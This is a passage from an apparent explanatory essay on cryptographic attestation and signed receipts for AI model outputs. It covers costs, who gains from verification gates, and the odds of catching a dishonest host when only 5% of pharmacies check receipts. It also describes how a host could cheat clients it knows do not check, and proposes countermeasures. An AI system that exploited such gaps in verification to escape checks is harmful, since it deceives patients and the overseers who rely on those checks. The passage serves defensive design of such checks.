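Ansari is more pessimistic about certificates that tie each output to its input, model and hardware, estimating that they are roughly five to ten years away. That estimate looks too long, because Phala says it already returns signed receipts with its responses, and Proof-of-Guardrail bound each message and response to an attestation on Amazon's existing hardware. Getting companies to add a trustworthy gate, and consumers to check its verdict, may well take longer than producing the certificates.

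### Who pays, and who gains

The computing overhead is fairly small. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that NVIDIA's newest graphics processors reach up to 98% of their normal speed in protected mode, though this is the vendor's own best-case figure. OpenAI hasn't announced a price for its service. Anthropic charges nothing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers pay their own cloud companies for storage and traffic.

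Besides adding to the bill, checking requires someone to read the code and keep the approved list up to date. A fail-closed client also stops working when a check fails for a harmless reason, and pharmacy staff with patients waiting will be tempted to turn the check off.

Whether anyone accepts these costs depends on who benefits:

- **Privacy:** The customer who pays for private inference gets the benefit, so companies can sell it.
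- **Secret weights:** The model's owner benefits directly and has good reason to insist on attestation before sending the weights to a host.
- **Correct prescriptions:** The patient benefits most, while the pharmacy does the checking. Liability and licensing rules can give the pharmacy a reason to bother.
- **Hazardous instructions:** The people who might be harmed take no part in the transaction. Neither the host nor a reader who wants the text gains anything from a gate.

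Companies are therefore likely to offer private inference well before they offer attested release gates. For hazardous instructions, it makes more sense to put the legal duty on the model's owner than on readers. The law could require the owner to give its decryption key only to software that includes an approved gate. A regulator would then supervise a few developers instead of millions of readers, although this wouldn't work for models whose weights are public.

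### When only some consumers check

Suppose that 5% of pharmacies check receipts, and a dishonest host alters 100 prescriptions sent to pharmacies at random. The chance that at least one of them reaches a pharmacy that checks is:

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

The host would almost certainly get caught, but about 95 of the altered prescriptions would still go to pharmacies that don't check. Some of the patients given those prescriptions could be harmed before anyone raised the alarm.

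A host that knows which clients check attestations can treat those clients honestly and cheat the others. Asking for an attestation reveals that a client is at least capable of checking, so the protected program should attach the evidence to every output, whether or not anyone asks for it. The host then can't tell which clients check the evidence. Sending requests through an independent relay, as Apple does and *OpenPcc* proposes, also makes it harder for the host to single out a particular user.

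These measures let the pharmacies that check deter cheating against the others, as long as they report what they find.
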